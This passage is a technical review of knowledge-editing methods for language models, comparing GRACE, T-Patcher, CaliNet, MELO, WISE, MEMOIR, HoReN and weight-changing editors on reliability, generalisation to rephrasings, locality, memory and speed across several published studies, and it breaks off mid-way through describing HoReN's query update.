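In the July 2026 study *Evaluating and Understanding Model Editing for Medical Vision Language Models*, GRACE often failed on the edited question itself, which doesn't fit the usual pattern. The researchers built a benchmark of 16,276 questions about X-rays and other medical images, and made either one edit or 200 sequential edits. They scored the answers the models wrote without being given any of the right tokens.

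Each cell gives the percentage after a single edit and after 200. The last two columns show how many previously right answers stayed right.

| Model | Edited question | Rephrasings of it | Same question, unrelated image | Another finding in the same image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-Med 7B | 57 / 33 | 47 / 39 | 47 / 28 | 4 / 1 |
| BioMed-Qwen 2B | 66 / 51 | 17 / 22 | 75 / 71 | 7 / 9 |
| HuatuoGPT-Vision 7B | 73 / 54 | 24 / 21 | 56 / 31 | 6 / 9 |
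| HuatuoGPT-Vision 34B | 61 / 53 | 19 / 15 | 64 / 47 | 9 / 15 |

The radius can't explain the first column, at least after a single edit, because the edited question is at distance zero from its own key and the value must apply. A more likely reason is that the researchers edited the last layer of the language model. If they replaced only one vector, as the original method does for generated text, there was no later attention layer to carry the change to the remaining tokens of the answer. A model generating freely might then start with the right word but continue with a different answer.

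The damage to other answers probably comes from the radius. The initial setting covered every query less than 90 degrees from the key. When the researchers compared 1.5 million pairs of vectors from medical images and questions, every pair was closer than that. If the queries at the edited layer are as tightly clustered, a single edit will activate on almost every query. The last column fits this explanation. After an edit about one finding, the model nearly always wrongly answers questions about another finding in the same image that it answered correctly before.

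GRACE did somewhat better on two general-purpose models in the same study. After 200 edits, its reliability was 49% on Janus-Pro-7B and 61% on Qwen3.5-2B. The researchers found that medical training makes the vectors cluster more tightly, which may explain some of the difference.

These results show that GRACE can fail badly with an unsuitable layer and radius. They are weak evidence about how well it could work on medical images with a better layer and radius.

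### Medical exam questions

In *Beyond Memorization*, Chen, Luo and colleagues (2025) tested single edits to two Llama 3 models and Qwen2.5-7B, using multiple-choice questions from medical exams. For each model, they chose questions it had answered wrongly. After editing with GRACE, the models got only 23% to 39% of these right, which isn't much better than guessing among four options.

They also varied what the edit should teach the model. It was either the bare answer, an explanation from a textbook, or a chain of reasoning that the model had written itself with the textbook's help. On Qwen, most other editors improved with the longer texts. GRACE's scores were exactly the same for all three: 23% on the edited questions, 32% on new clinical cases that relied on the same fact, and 69% on questions the model had previously got right. (For the Llama models, GRACE's scores in this comparison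 are identical to those of another method, AnyEdit, so they are probably a copying error.)

Chen and colleagues speculate that GRACE is less sensitive to an edit's content because it acts only on inputs close to a stored key. The edits may never have fired during the tests, which would be the simplest explanation for the three identical sets of scores. The tests shuffled the answer options and asked the model to write out its reasoning before answering. If the prompts used for editing had a different format, even the edited question could have fallen outside the key's radius. This would also explain why the model did better on the new cases than on the questions it had been edited to answer.

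A problem with this explanation is that it requires the unedited model, under the test conditions, to also get only 69% of the questions it previously answered correctly. Running the unedited model through the same test would show whether it does, but the published starting scores are only the 0% and 100% that follow from how the researchers chose the questions. If the explanation is correct, the study provides little evidence about whether GRACE can store medical facts. It would instead show that a different prompt format alone can disable an edit, which matters to any developer whose users reach the model through templates that change.

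### Programming models

*Model Editing for LLMs4Code* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2024) compared six editors on three programming models with 3 to 7 billion parameters. In one task, the edit corrected the Python code a model wrote for a short description. For the generalisation test, another language model reworded each description freely. The locality test used the five most similar descriptions that the edit shouldn't affect, which is a harder test than using random ones.

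GRACE was the best of the six at making the corrections and leaving other outputs alone. But on the reworded descriptions, almost none of its outputs exactly matched the wanted code. Exact match is a strict standard for code, since two different programs can do the same job, but GRACE met it on the original descriptions. Li and colleagues examined individual cases and concluded that GRACE's queries don't capture an input's meaning well enough. They got much better results by adding a separate encoder trained to recognise rewordings.

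### Why edits generalised on T5

Hartvigsen and colleagues reasonably reported that GRACE's edits generalise, since most of the unseen wordings in their T5 test eventually matched a key. But their test conditions were much more favourable than those in the later studies.

The largest difference is probably that the T5 edits included half of each question's wordings, so a new wording only had to be close to one of several already processed. In the later tests, GRACE usually receives one wording of each fact and is then tested on another. A developer could copy the T5 approach by writing several rephrasings of every correction and entering each as an edit, but this would make the codebook larger.

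The keys also came from T5's encoder, which represents the input for the rest of the model to use and doesn't have to predict the next word at each position. T5 normally ends every input with the same marker token, so two rephrasings have the same last token, whereas in GPT-2 or Llama their last tokens can differ.

It is uncertain how much the encoder helps. In Rizwan and colleagues' tests, GRACE's edits carried over to more of CounterFact's rephrasings on T5-small than on Llama-2-7B. But the gap between CounterFact and zsRE on T5-small was far larger, so the dataset mattered more than the model.

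Hartvigsen and colleagues compared several radii and layers on T5. A radius of 1 is large for that model, but in layer 20 of Llama-2-7B the same radius may not catch any rephrasings. Developers therefore need to tune the radius for each model, though Lin and colleagues' results suggest that tuning isn't always enough. None of the four radii they tried caught most of the rephrasings without serious damage.

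### Consequences of an edit

An edit that works for every rephrasing may still leave the model inconsistent. Hartvigsen and colleagues give the example of correcting a model's answer about the latest pandemic. The model's answer about the second-to-last pandemic stays the same, although it should now be the disease the model used to call the latest.

Changing the radius can't solve this. If the question about the second-to-last pandemic falls outside the radius, the model gives its old answer. If it falls inside, the model uses a value trained to produce the name of the latest pandemic, which is also wrong. GRACE stores an output for a region of queries, and nothing in its training connects that output to other facts. This fits the December 2025 comparison, where GRACE changed each of the four models' scores on MQuAKE's combined questions by at most a point.

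In a more practical version of the problem, the July 2026 medical study corrected a model on an image with one finding, then tested it on images with the same finding and at least one other. After 200 edits, GRACE fixed only 6% to 26% of the wrong answers. LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains small added matrices, fixed 34% to 68%, but it also ruined most of the model's right answers to other questions about the same diseases, so it wasn't a usable alternative.

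One reply is that some corrections shouldn't spread. Sutton and colleagues designed their editor for this case, where a developer may want to change the answer to one exact prompt, leave everything else alone, and remove the change later. If software sends the model the same fixed prompt every day, how the edit handles rephrasings doesn't matter. A narrow edit can also be a temporary fix until the next version of the model.

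This argument supports narrow edits in general more than it supports GRACE. A lookup table in front of the model also corrects exact prompts, and it is easier to inspect and undo. It can't match an unrelated question by accident, and it doesn't need access to the model's internal activations. GRACE is worth the extra trouble only if it also corrects a useful share of rephrased questions, and on large decoder-only models it often corrects few of them.

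## Storage, speed and interference as edits accumulate

T-Patcher, CaliNet and GRACE each put all their corrections into one layer, so a new correction can interfere with the others and may slow the model down. It also takes up memory, though this is the smallest of the three problems. A lookup table in front of a model, by contrast, can grow to any size without one entry affecting another.

### Memory

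A T-Patcher patch on BART-base and a GRACE entry on the small T5 both happen to contain 1,537 numbers (768 + 1 + 768 for the patch and 1,024 + 512 + 1 for the entry). CaliNet needs fewer per fact because its facts share slots. On T5-base, it uses 256 slots for 1,000 facts, or about 393 numbers per fact.

Several edits can also share one GRACE entry. The 137 keys that covered 1,000 zsRE edits contain 210,569 numbers, or 0.35% of the model. That averages 211 numbers per edit, but the edits were 200 questions in five wordings each, so the average per question is 1,053.

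Huang and colleagues report that their longest runs made BERT-base 1.4% larger and BART-base 4.5% larger. On FEVER, they made 998 edits to BERT-base with one patch each. At 1,537 parameters per patch, that adds 1.53 million parameters to the model's 110 million, which matches the reported 1.4%. On zsRE, they made 2,308 edits to BART-base, and one patch each would have added only 2.6% to its 139 million parameters. Growth of 4.5% means about 4,070 patches, or an average of 1.76 per edit, because each wrong token needed its own patch.

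Llama 3 8B, a common test model in 2026, has queries of 4,096 numbers and 14,336 neurons in each feed-forward layer. The table shows what 10,000 edits would add to the model if GRACE edited the second matrix of a feed-forward layer, as it did in T5, and every edit needed its own key.

| Method | Numbers per part | Parts | Total | Share of the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T-Patcher, one patch per edit | 8,193 | 10,000 | 82 million | 1.0% |
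| T-Patcher, 1.76 patches per edit | 8,193 | 17,600 | 144 million | 1.8% |
| CaliNet, 256 slots per 1,000 facts | 8,192 | 2,560 | 21 million | 0.3% |
| GRACE, one key per edit | 18,433 | 10,000 | 184 million | 2.3% |

At two bytes per number, even the GRACE codebook takes less than 0.4 GB, compared with 16 GB for the model. T-Patcher's training memory would be larger than its patches. With one query from each of 40,000 examples, the memory would contain 164 million numbers, though the model can answer questions without them.

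### Speed

T-Patcher and CaliNet should hardly slow a model down. Each patch or slot is one more neuron, so adding 10,000 of them to Llama 3 8B would increase the computation per token by about 1%.

Searching the codebook slows GRACE down. To measure by how much, Hartvigsen and colleagues made 5,000 edits to T5 with a radius of 0.1, small enough that the codebook grew to about 4,500 keys. On average, the edited model took 1.32 times as long to answer as the unedited one. The slowdown didn't increase as the codebook grew, because the hardware compares a query with all the keys at once. The researchers expect the slowdown to stay constant until the codebook no longer fits in memory.

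Searching the stored keys takes more computation as keys are added. On Llama 3 8B, comparing a query with 10,000 keys takes 143 million multiplications, about 2% of the work of processing one token. With 560,000 keys, the search would take as much arithmetic as processing the token itself. For a few thousand corrections, the search should add little computation.

At 18.9 seconds each, 2,308 T-Patcher edits on zsRE take about 12 hours on a V100. CaliNet trains its added layer on a complete list of facts, so the training adds up if the list keeps growing. If a developer adds 100 facts a week and retrains the layer on the whole list each time, ten weeks of training would take 275,000 steps at the 50 steps per fact that Dong and colleagues used. Training once at the end would take 50,000.

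### T-Patcher: more patches that can misfire

For their longest runs, Huang and colleagues used each editing set as a single stream instead of splitting it into 20. On the same streams, they also ran the SERAC variant and fine-tuning of all layers with the KL penalty. Without edits, the model would have made 1,231 mistakes on the FEVER stream and 2,766 on the zsRE stream.

| Dataset | Editor | Edits made | Generalisation | Edit retention | Training-set retention | Test-set retention |
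|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FEVER | T-Patcher | 998 | 0.82 | 1.00 | 0.999 | 1.000 |
| FEVER | Fine-tuning | 1,250 | 0.54 | 0.16 | 0.998 | 1.002 |
| FEVER | SERAC variant | 1,588 | 0.89 | 1.00 | 0.717 | 0.709 |
| zsRE | T-Patcher | 2,308 | 0.81 | 0.97 | 0.912 | 0.948 |
| zsRE | Fine-tuning | 2,821 | 0.69 | 0.14 | 0.936 | 0.974 |
| zsRE | SERAC variant | 3,558 | 0.90 | 0.97 | 0.728 | 0.694 |

T-Patcher made 458 fewer edits on zsRE than the unedited model had mistakes, and 233 fewer on FEVER, because one patch can correct several mistakes. If an early patch for "Who is the Pope?" also fires on "Who's the pope right now?", the model gets the second question right without another edit. The 458 and 233 are net figures, since a patch that makes a right answer wrong creates an extra edit. The SERAC variant made 792 more edits on zsRE than the unedited model had mistakes, so its stored answers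 must have made at least that many right answers wrong.

T-Patcher prevented mistakes on the zsRE stream but lost accuracy on other questions. Huang and colleagues point out that the test set differs from the stream, and the original model was only about half as accurate on it. They also suggest that the patches may slightly overfit the edits. The difference between the sets can't fully explain the loss, because accuracy fell even further on training examples, which come from the same data as the stream. Timing may also matter, because the model answers a question in the stream with, on average, only about half of the final patches in place, whereas the retention tests run with all of them.

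The losses grew roughly in line with the number of edits. After the short zsRE streams of about 139 mistakes, the model lost 0.3% of its accuracy on training examples and 0.4% on test questions. After 2,308 edits, it lost 8.8% and 5.2%. The number of edits was about 17 times as large, while the loss was 29 times as large on training examples and 13 times as large on test questions.

Many triggers that each misfire very rarely would produce this pattern. If every patch spoiled one right answer in 45,000, the effect of a single patch would be too small to notice, but 4,070 patches would spoil about 9%. (The limit on false activations that Sutton and colleagues proved for their editor weakens with more edits for the same reason.) At that rate, 10,000 edits would leave BART-base with about two thirds of its original accuracy on those questions. This extrapolation is rough, and no published T-Patcher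 run seems to be long enough to check it.

FEVER was affected much less, probably because it needed only a quarter as many patches. Each FEVER claim also produces only one relevant query to the edited layer, while a zsRE answer produces one for every token. A false activation on any of those tokens can make the answer wrong.

On zsRE, fine-tuning preserved more of the original accuracy than T-Patcher did but kept only 14% of its corrections.

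### CaliNet: too few slots, up to a point

CaliNet filled in every blank correctly after training on 10 facts, but just over 60% of them after training on 5,000. Dong and colleagues trained a new layer for each set of facts, so this decline doesn't come from later edits overwriting earlier ones. They also varied the number of slots, and the table gives exact match on T5-base.

| Slots | 100 facts | 1,000 facts |
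|---|---|---|
| 16 | 72.16% | 17.63% |
| 64 | 81.65% | 50.87% |
| 256 | 82.91% | 71.18% |
| 1,024 | 82.91% | 72.92% |
| 3,072 | 83.54% | 73.12% |

With 1,000 facts, increasing the number of slots from 16 to 256 raises exact match by more than 50 points, so 16 is clearly too few. Increasing it from 256 to 3,072 adds only two points. Something other than the number of slots then limits the score, because 3,072 slots reach 83.54% on the shorter list.

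That limit might come from the test, which probably gets harder as the list grows. A longer list is likely to include several people from the same place, so when a blank hides the subject, the model can give a true answer that the test counts as wrong. Continued pretraining's exact match is also nine points lower with the longer list, even though it trains all the model's weights and so should have plenty of capacity.

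Dong and colleagues don't say how many slots they used for 5,000 facts, so it is unclear how much using more slots would have reduced the drop to 60%. A developer can test this with little compute by doubling the number of slots and retraining. Adding slots might also increase side effects, since CaliNet has no threshold to keep slots inactive, but the slot test measured only the corrected facts.

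### GRACE: regions that crowd each other

In the 3,000-edit runs on T5, Hartvigsen and colleagues found the same trade-off between small and large radii as in their shorter tests, but the results stopped changing above a radius of 6.0. The middle blocks worked well at radii of both 0.1 and 3.0. Block 6, however, retained its edits poorly with a small radius, and its results fluctuated widely during the run with a radius of 2.0.

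The codebook's growth slowed over time, which Hartvigsen and colleagues took as a sign that the radii adapt to the data. The stream's design also helped, because it repeated the same 1,000 questions in different wordings, making later edits increasingly likely to land near an existing key with the right answer. Growth would not slow this way on a stream of unrelated facts, as the biographies showed.

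Each split can undo earlier edits, so the problem gets worse as more keys with different answers crowd into the same region. In Rizwan and colleagues' test of MELO, the share of forgotten entries rose from 9% after 50 edits to 19% after 300.

Extra storage doesn't reduce interference, because the problem is that keys lie too close together in the query space. A smaller initial radius reduces the conflicts but misses more rephrasings. Editing at a layer that keeps different questions further apart would help more, if the model has one.

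### GRACE and its rivals after 10,000 edits

Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), who developed GEDIT, ran the largest recent comparison in *Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit*. They made 10,000 CounterFact edits, one at a time, on three models, but did not include T-Patcher or CaliNet.

The table includes three editors not described above. WISE stores its edits in a trained side module, and MEMOIR assigns them to different parts of an added memory. AlphaEdit changes the model's weights, but only in directions that hardly affect its existing knowledge. The table shows AlphaEdit-BE, the team's own improved version. Each cell gives the figures for Llama 3 8B, GPT-J and GPT2-XL, in that order.

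| Editor | Memory, GB | Time, seconds | Edited prompts | Rephrasings | Other facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IKE | 46 / 37 / 11 | 1.28 / 0.71 / 0.32 | 100.0 / 75.3 / 61.0 | 51.2 / 32.5 / 23.1 | 21.1 / 12.0 / 10.1 |
| SERAC | 37 / 27 / 9 | 0.62 / 0.45 / 0.17 | 0.0 / 0.0 / 0.0 | 0.0 / 0.0 / 0.0 | 21.6 / 12.5 / 10.2 |
| GRACE | 36 / 26 / 8 | 0.55 / 0.33 / 0.16 | 100.0 / 96.1 / 98.7 | 13.8 / 5.1 / 7.5 | 21.6 / 12.0 / 10.6 |
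| WISE | 37 / 29 / 8 | 0.38 / 0.25 / 0.08 | 97.2 / 80.0 / 68.9 | 22.5 / 46.7 / 25.0 | 15.8 / 11.0 / 9.5 |
| MEMOIR | 39 / 30 / 9 | 0.47 / 0.28 / 0.14 | 78.1 / 85.5 / 76.3 | 40.2 / 40.4 / 29.6 | 21.5 / 12.2 / 10.4 |
| AlphaEdit-BE | 36 / 26 / 8 | 0.32 / 0.20 / 0.07 | 92.5 / 95.6 / 90.2 | 71.4 / 61.5 / 59.4 | 20.8 / 11.9 / 9.2 |

The last column is not on the same scale as the locality scores of nearly 100% in the December 2025 comparison. The paper defines locality as the share of unrelated prompts for which the model still gives its original output, so an unedited model would score 100%. SERAC made no successful corrections, so it probably left the models almost unchanged, yet it scores only 21.6% on Llama 3. The column must therefore measure something else, most likely the share of prompts that get the true answer. In the same team's test with 2,000 edits, the unedited Llama 3 got 21.3%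 of such answers right. GRACE's 21.6% thus means almost no measurable damage, though only the roughly one-fifth of prompts that the unedited model answered correctly could have shown any.

GRACE still gives the wanted answer to nearly every edited prompt after 10,000 edits, so the codebook doesn't lose corrections at this scale. But it again does poorly on rephrased prompts. On GPT-J it gets 5.1% of them right, compared with 22.5% after 2,000 edits in the earlier test, and on GPT2-XL it gets 7.5%, compared with 21.8%. Crowding could cause these drops, but the evidence is weak because the score on Llama 3 rose from 10.3% to 13.8% and the two tests may have used different radii.

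The memory column agrees with the arithmetic above. At four bytes per number, 10,000 entries on Llama 3 take about 0.7 GB. The model alone takes 32 GB, so an increase that small may not show after rounding.

The paper calls these per-edit inference times, which probably means the time to answer a prompt. They can't be the time to make an edit, because the paper's weight-changing method took nine hours for 10,000 edits, or 3.2 seconds each. AlphaEdit-BE adds nothing to the finished model, so its times should match those of an unedited one. In that case, GRACE makes answers take about 1.7 times as long on Llama 3 and GPT-J, and more than twice as long on GPT2-XL. Comparing a query with 10,000 keys shouldn't take that much arithmetic, so a better implementation might bring the slowdown closer to the 1.32 times reported by Hartvigsen and colleagues.

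SERAC's zeros probably reflect a faulty set-up, since nearly all of its corrections succeeded in Yao and colleagues' single-edit tests. The team that reported these results also built the strongest method in the table. The large difference between GRACE and AlphaEdit-BE on rephrasings is still credible, because other teams got similarly low scores for GRACE.

### Weight-changing editors no longer have to collapse

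A main argument for freezing the model was that editors such as MEND and MEMIT ruined it after a few hundred or a few thousand edits. Two 2026 papers explain much of this collapse and show how to largely prevent it.

Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Norm Anchors Make Model Edits Last*, traced it to a feedback loop. Each edit computes a new value vector for the edited matrix to return. If earlier edits have made the matrix larger, the new value tends to be longer too, and writing it in enlarges the matrix further. Suppose each edit increases the matrix's squared size by 0.1%. After 1,000 edits it is 2.7 times as large, and after 10,000 it is about 22,000 times as large. Their remedy, Norm-Anchor Scaling (NAS), keeps the direction of each new value v but resets its length:

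v ← τv / |v|

Here τ is the typical length of such values on the unedited model, which the researchers estimate from a few trial edits.

They then applied every edit in the full datasets one at a time, 20,877 on CounterFact and 19,086 on zsRE. Each table cell gives the scores on edited prompts, rephrasings and other facts.

| Model | Editor | CounterFact | zsRE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | none | 7.2 / 9.4 / 89.8 | 36.1 / 35.1 / 32.1 |
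| Llama 3 8B | AlphaEdit | 66.3 / 58.8 / 50.0 | 22.3 / 20.3 / 1.6 |
| Llama 3 8B | NAS | 98.0 / 82.7 / 60.4 | 93.2 / 88.3 / 32.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | none | 12.6 / 15.3 / 86.2 | 34.8 / 33.8 / 38.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | AlphaEdit | 84.6 / 58.4 / 69.0 | 97.3 / 86.2 / 40.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | NAS | 90.4 / 55.1 / 73.2 | 96.8 / 88.1 / 42.5 |
| GPT-J | none | 15.1 / 17.6 / 83.7 | 27.2 / 26.4 / 27.2 |
| GPT-J | AlphaEdit | 62.7 / 54.6 / 54.7 | 86.1 / 79.4 / 21.8 |
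| GPT-J | NAS | 98.7 / 90.7 / 60.8 | 92.1 / 85.0 / 22.2 |

Plain MEMIT had collapsed by the end of these runs, and Llama 3 answered 1% of the edited zsRE prompts correctly. NAS kept accuracy above 90% on every model.

However, the edits did harm the models. On CounterFact, Llama 3's score on other facts fell from 89.8% to 60.4%. This appears to be the looser score, which compares the probabilities of two answers. GRACE also lost ten points on that score after 2,000 edits, and nobody seems to have reported its score after 20,000. Llama 3 shows no loss with NAS on zsRE's test, which is less sensitive.

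*Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit* avoids the loop in another way. It makes sequential editing give the same result as one large batch edit. For each edit, the editor needs a key k and a residual r, the difference between the wanted value and what the original matrix W₀ returns. It keeps two running sums:

A = λK₀K₀ᵀ + Σ kᵢkᵢᵀ

B = Σ rᵢkᵢᵀ

K₀ contains keys for the knowledge to preserve, and λ sets how strongly to protect it. For each new edit, the editor adds one term to each sum and computes the edited matrix as W₀ + BA⁻¹. Mistakes in size can't compound because the editor always starts from the original matrix rather than from an already edited one.

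The paper's proof includes an example in which every matrix is a single number. All keys are 1, λK₀K₀ᵀ is 1, and each of ten edits has a residual of 1. An editor that ignores earlier edits adds ½ each time, moving the weight 5 from its original value. One that protects earlier keys, as the usual sequential AlphaEdit does, moves it 2.02. The batch-equivalent editor moves it about 0.91, and the total never exceeds 1 however many such edits follow. Real edits have different keys, but the measured growth for the three editors followed the same order.

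With this change, MEMIT's scores on Qwen3-8B declined gradually between 1,000 and 10,000 CounterFact edits, from 98.8% to 91.3% on edited prompts, from 54.4% to 49.0% on rephrasings, and from 72.5% to 70.5% on the MMLU exam questions. The exact match with batch editing holds only if the edited layers have independent targets. It also depends on the method of calculation, because updating the inverse and the weights step by step let rounding errors build up, and the score on edited prompts fell to 81.2%.

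The running sums don't grow with the number of edits. On Llama 3 8B, they take up about 1 GB per edited layer, as much as a GRACE codebook with 14,300 entries at the same precision. The editor needs the sums only to make further edits, and the finished model is no larger or slower than the original.

The collapse of older editors is therefore no longer a good reason to freeze a model. Freezing the weights still makes it easy to restore the original model, but so does keeping a copy.

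### Retraining and discarding the patches

Huang and colleagues suggest using T-Patcher for an immediate fix, then fine-tuning the original model on all the accumulated mistakes and removing the patches. Hartvigsen and colleagues likewise see GRACE as a way to make quick fixes between larger rounds of retraining.

Huang and colleagues present retraining as a way to limit the model's size, but growth of a few per cent hardly justifies it. False activations are a good enough reason to retrain. Judging by the losses in the long and short runs, a developer using BART-base on zsRE who wanted to lose no more than 1% of the original accuracy on training examples would have to retrain after roughly 250 to 450 edits.

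They didn't test the proposal, and fine-tuning on the mistakes alone would be risky. In Hartvigsen and colleagues' test, periodically retraining T5 on earlier edits badly damaged its original performance. Mixing in some of the original training data should reduce the damage. T-Patcher's users already need some of that data for the stored queries, but GRACE's users may have none.

Retraining also makes the old patches unusable. Once the lower layers change, the same question produces a different query, so a patch may fail to activate on the mistake it was added to fix, or may activate on a different input. The 40,000 stored queries also go out of date. The developer has to remove all the patches, record new queries, test the retrained model on every past correction, and add new patches for those it still gets wrong.

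The batch-equivalent editors might replace fine-tuning for this step. A developer could patch each mistake as it comes in, then write the accumulated corrections into the original weights once a month, after saving a copy of those weights. Nobody seems to have tested this combination.

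## Later designs that change the store or the trigger

GRACE retains its corrections well, but each one is a single vector that applies only to queries close to its key. Later designs store more than a single vector per correction, put many edits into shared weights, or change how they match queries to keys. Most of the evidence comes from teams testing their own methods, and the teams score answers differently, so the numbers below are comparable only within a table.

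### MELO: a small weight change in place of a vector

Yu, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *MELO*, kept a GRACE-style lookup but changed what it retrieves. When a query matches, MELO switches on a small change to the weights of several layers, called a LoRA block. For a weight matrix W, the changed matrix is

W′ = W + BA

where B has only p columns and A has only p rows. In one test on a small T5 with p = 2, a matrix of 1,024 × 512 had 524,288 weights, while its block had 2 × (1,024 + 512) = 3,072.

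MELO trains each block on a batch of edits and then leaves it alone, so later batches can't overwrite it. With 100 edits per batch and blocks in four layers, 1,000 edits need 122,880 trained numbers, compared with 512,000 if GRACE stored one value per edit. This count excludes MELO's keys, one per edit, which add at least another 512,000 numbers. Training in batches also made MELO about 50 times as fast as GRACE, at 2,464 edits per minute compared with 48.

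MELO's trigger works much like GRACE's. Nearby keys with the same answer form a cluster, which has a radius and is centred on their average. If a query falls within the radius of the nearest cluster, MELO finds the closest key in that cluster and switches on that key's block. Otherwise the model uses its original weights. Conflicting edits shrink a cluster's radius, which is why MELO forgot so many entries in Rizwan and colleagues' test.

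Yu, Chen and colleagues used the three tasks from the GRACE paper. They scored the biographies by perplexity, for which lower is better. Higher scores are better on the other two tasks.

| Task and model | Scored on | GRACE | MELO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Court topics, BERT | original test | 0.81 | 0.96 |
| Court topics, BERT | edits | 0.82 | 0.92 |
| Questions, T5 | original test | 0.69 | 0.72 |
| Questions, T5 | edits | 0.96 | 0.98 |
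| Questions, T5 | new wordings | 0.94 | 0.97 |
| Biographies, GPT2-XL | web text | 15.84 | 17.45 |
| Biographies, GPT2-XL | edits | 7.14 | 1.04 |
| Biographies, GPT2-XL | accurate sentences | 10.00 | 2.66 |

GRACE's figures exactly match those reported by Hartvigsen and colleagues, except for the score for new wordings, so they were probably copied rather than measured again.

The benefit of a richer correction is clearest on the biographies. At GRACE's perplexity of 7.14, the model had almost no chance of reproducing a 20-token sentence word for word. At a perplexity of 1.04, the chance is about 46%. A LoRA block can affect every token as the model writes, while GRACE replaces only one vector.

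The unedited model had a perplexity of 8.7 on the accurate sentences, which needed no correction. MELO lowered it to 2.66, so its blocks must have been active on those sentences too. This did no harm, because the blocks had learned text from the same Wikipedia entries, but it suggests that the clusters cover more than the edits.

### WISE: one edited copy for all edits

*WISE* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2024) stores edits in a copy of the second matrix of one late feed-forward layer instead of in separate entries. It trains only this copy, called the side memory. The model uses the copy for inputs that concern an edit and the original matrix for everything else.

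To choose between them, WISE measures how much the copy would change the layer's output. With a standing for the layer's neuron activations, W for the original matrix and W′ for the copy, the measure is

Δ(x) = |a(W′ − W)|

Before any edits the two matrices are identical, so Δ is zero for every input. Training then has to make Δ large for edits and keep it small for unrelated examples. It does so by adding this term to the usual loss on the right answer:

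max(0, Δ(unrelated) − α) + max(0, β − Δ(edit)) + max(0, γ − Δ(edit) + Δ(unrelated))

T-Patcher lacks this kind of hinge loss, in which the constants are limits rather than weights. *HoReN* lists the settings α = 5, β = 20 and γ = 10. If Δ is 8 for an unrelated example and 17 for an edit, the terms are 3, 3 and 1. Once Δ is below 5 for the unrelated example and above 20 for the edit, the first two terms are zero. The third is also zero because the gap is at least 15, so the loss is zero and gives no gradient.

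When the model is in use, WISE switches to the copy if Δ exceeds the smallest value recorded for any edit. Because all edits share this threshold, one edit with an unusually small Δ lowers it for the others, and more unrelated inputs may then go through the copy.

To reduce interference, WISE divides the edits into groups and trains each group by changing only a random subset of the weights in its own copy. It then merges the copies. If each subset contains 20% of the weights, any two subsets share about 4%. Wang and colleagues found that some overlap helps when merging the copies, although it also lets edits conflict.

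Their own test used Llama-2-7B and zsRE. Each cell gives reliability, generalisation and locality.

| Edits | GRACE | WISE |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.99 / 0.36 / 1.00 | 0.98 / 0.92 / 1.00 |
| 10 | 0.96 / 0.16 / 1.00 | 0.94 / 0.88 / 1.00 |
| 100 | 0.96 / 0.15 / 1.00 | 0.90 / 0.81 / 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 0.93 / 0.08 / 1.00 | 0.77 / 0.72 / 1.00 |

WISE gets far more rephrasings right than GRACE, but loses nearly a quarter of its edits by the end of the longest run. Its scores on the edited questions and on their rephrasings fall together, which suggests that either the shared weights no longer hold the answers or the router no longer sends the edited questions to the copy.

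The perfect locality scores also do not guarantee that a model keeps its general abilities after editing. *Generalizable Lifelong Model Editing via Preference Optimization* (Jung, Son and Lim, 2026) reports results on five general benchmarks for Llama 3.1 8B after a long series of edits. With GRACE, all five scores matched the unedited model's to three decimal places. With WISE, three stayed within 2.4 points of the unedited model's, but reading comprehension (SQuADv2) fell from 0.503 to 0.129 and instruction following (IFEval) from 0.532 to 0.209. WISE leaves the original matrix intact, so it must have been sending many of these prompts through the edited copy.

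When the same study let the edited models write their answers freely, WISE got only 19% of the edited MQuAKE prompts right, compared with 48% when the test supplied the correct preceding tokens. GRACE got 4% and 31% respectively. Since other teams report reliability above 90% for GRACE on similar models, the study's version of GRACE was probably badly configured. Jung and colleagues were also testing a rival method, so their study is poor evidence about how WISE and GRACE compare on edits.

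### MEMOIR: a sparse part of a shared memory

MEMOIR also puts all its edits into one extra matrix, a residual memory whose output is added to the feed-forward layer's normal output. Each edit can change only a small part of the matrix, determined by the input's strongest activations. Unrelated questions should activate different neurons, so their edits should change mostly different weights.

MEMOIR also stores each edit's activation pattern. For a new input, it finds the stored pattern with the most overlap and uses the matching part of the memory if the overlap is large enough. A rephrased input can therefore match even if it activates a few different neurons.

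In *LadderEdit*, Yu, Qiu and colleagues (2026) tested MEMOIR alongside GRACE, MELO and WISE. The table leaves out their own method because the test gave it the edit to use, while the other four methods had to find the edit themselves. Each cell gives reliability, generalisation and locality. WikiBigEdit is a large set of facts from Wikidata.

| Editor | 100 zsRE edits, Llama 3 8B | 2,000 zsRE edits, Llama 3 8B | 50,000 WikiBigEdit edits, Qwen2.5-7B |
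|---|---|---|---|
| GRACE | 1.00 / 0.39 / 1.00 | 1.00 / 0.34 / 1.00 | 0.99 / 0.28 / 1.00 |
| MELO | 0.81 / 0.76 / 0.96 | 0.55 / 0.49 / 0.89 | 0.45 / 0.40 / 0.85 |
| WISE | 0.62 / 0.60 / 1.00 | 0.55 / 0.52 / 1.00 | 0.43 / 0.41 / 1.00 |
| MEMOIR | 0.87 / 0.84 / 0.95 | 0.71 / 0.62 / 0.77 | 0.66 / 0.68 / 0.73 |

After 50,000 edits, MEMOIR answers more than twice as many rephrased questions correctly as GRACE. But it gets a third of the edited questions wrong and changes about a quarter of the answers to unrelated ones. GRACE is still the best choice in this table for a company that needs every edited prompt to work and nothing else to change.

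MEMOIR also takes little space. It needs 0.14 GB for 10,000 edits on Llama 3 8B, slightly more than one of that model's feed-forward matrices at two bytes per number.

### HoReN: a different way to find the right key

HoReN goes back to a codebook of separate entries and changes how a query finds its entry. It compares only the directions of vectors and ignores the query's length. It also builds the query by averaging the vectors of the last 60% of the prompt's tokens instead of using only the last token's vector, so the query depends less on the final word.

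Averaging over too few or too many of the prompt's tokens worsens the results. With 1,000 zsRE edits on Llama 3.1 8B, generalisation stayed between 0.47 and 0.67 when the average covered 30% of the tokens or fewer. Covering 80% or more lowered locality to between 0.74 and 0.84, because the average then included openings that many prompts share.

The most unusual change is a step that moves the query towards the stored keys before the final comparison. It comes from Hopfield networks, models of memory in which a noisy input settles step by step onto a stored pattern. Let K hold one key per row, with the query q and all keys scaled to length 1. HoReN computes

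p = softmax(βqKᵀ)

q_new = pK, scaled to length 1

q ← (1 − γ)q + γq_new, scaled to length 1

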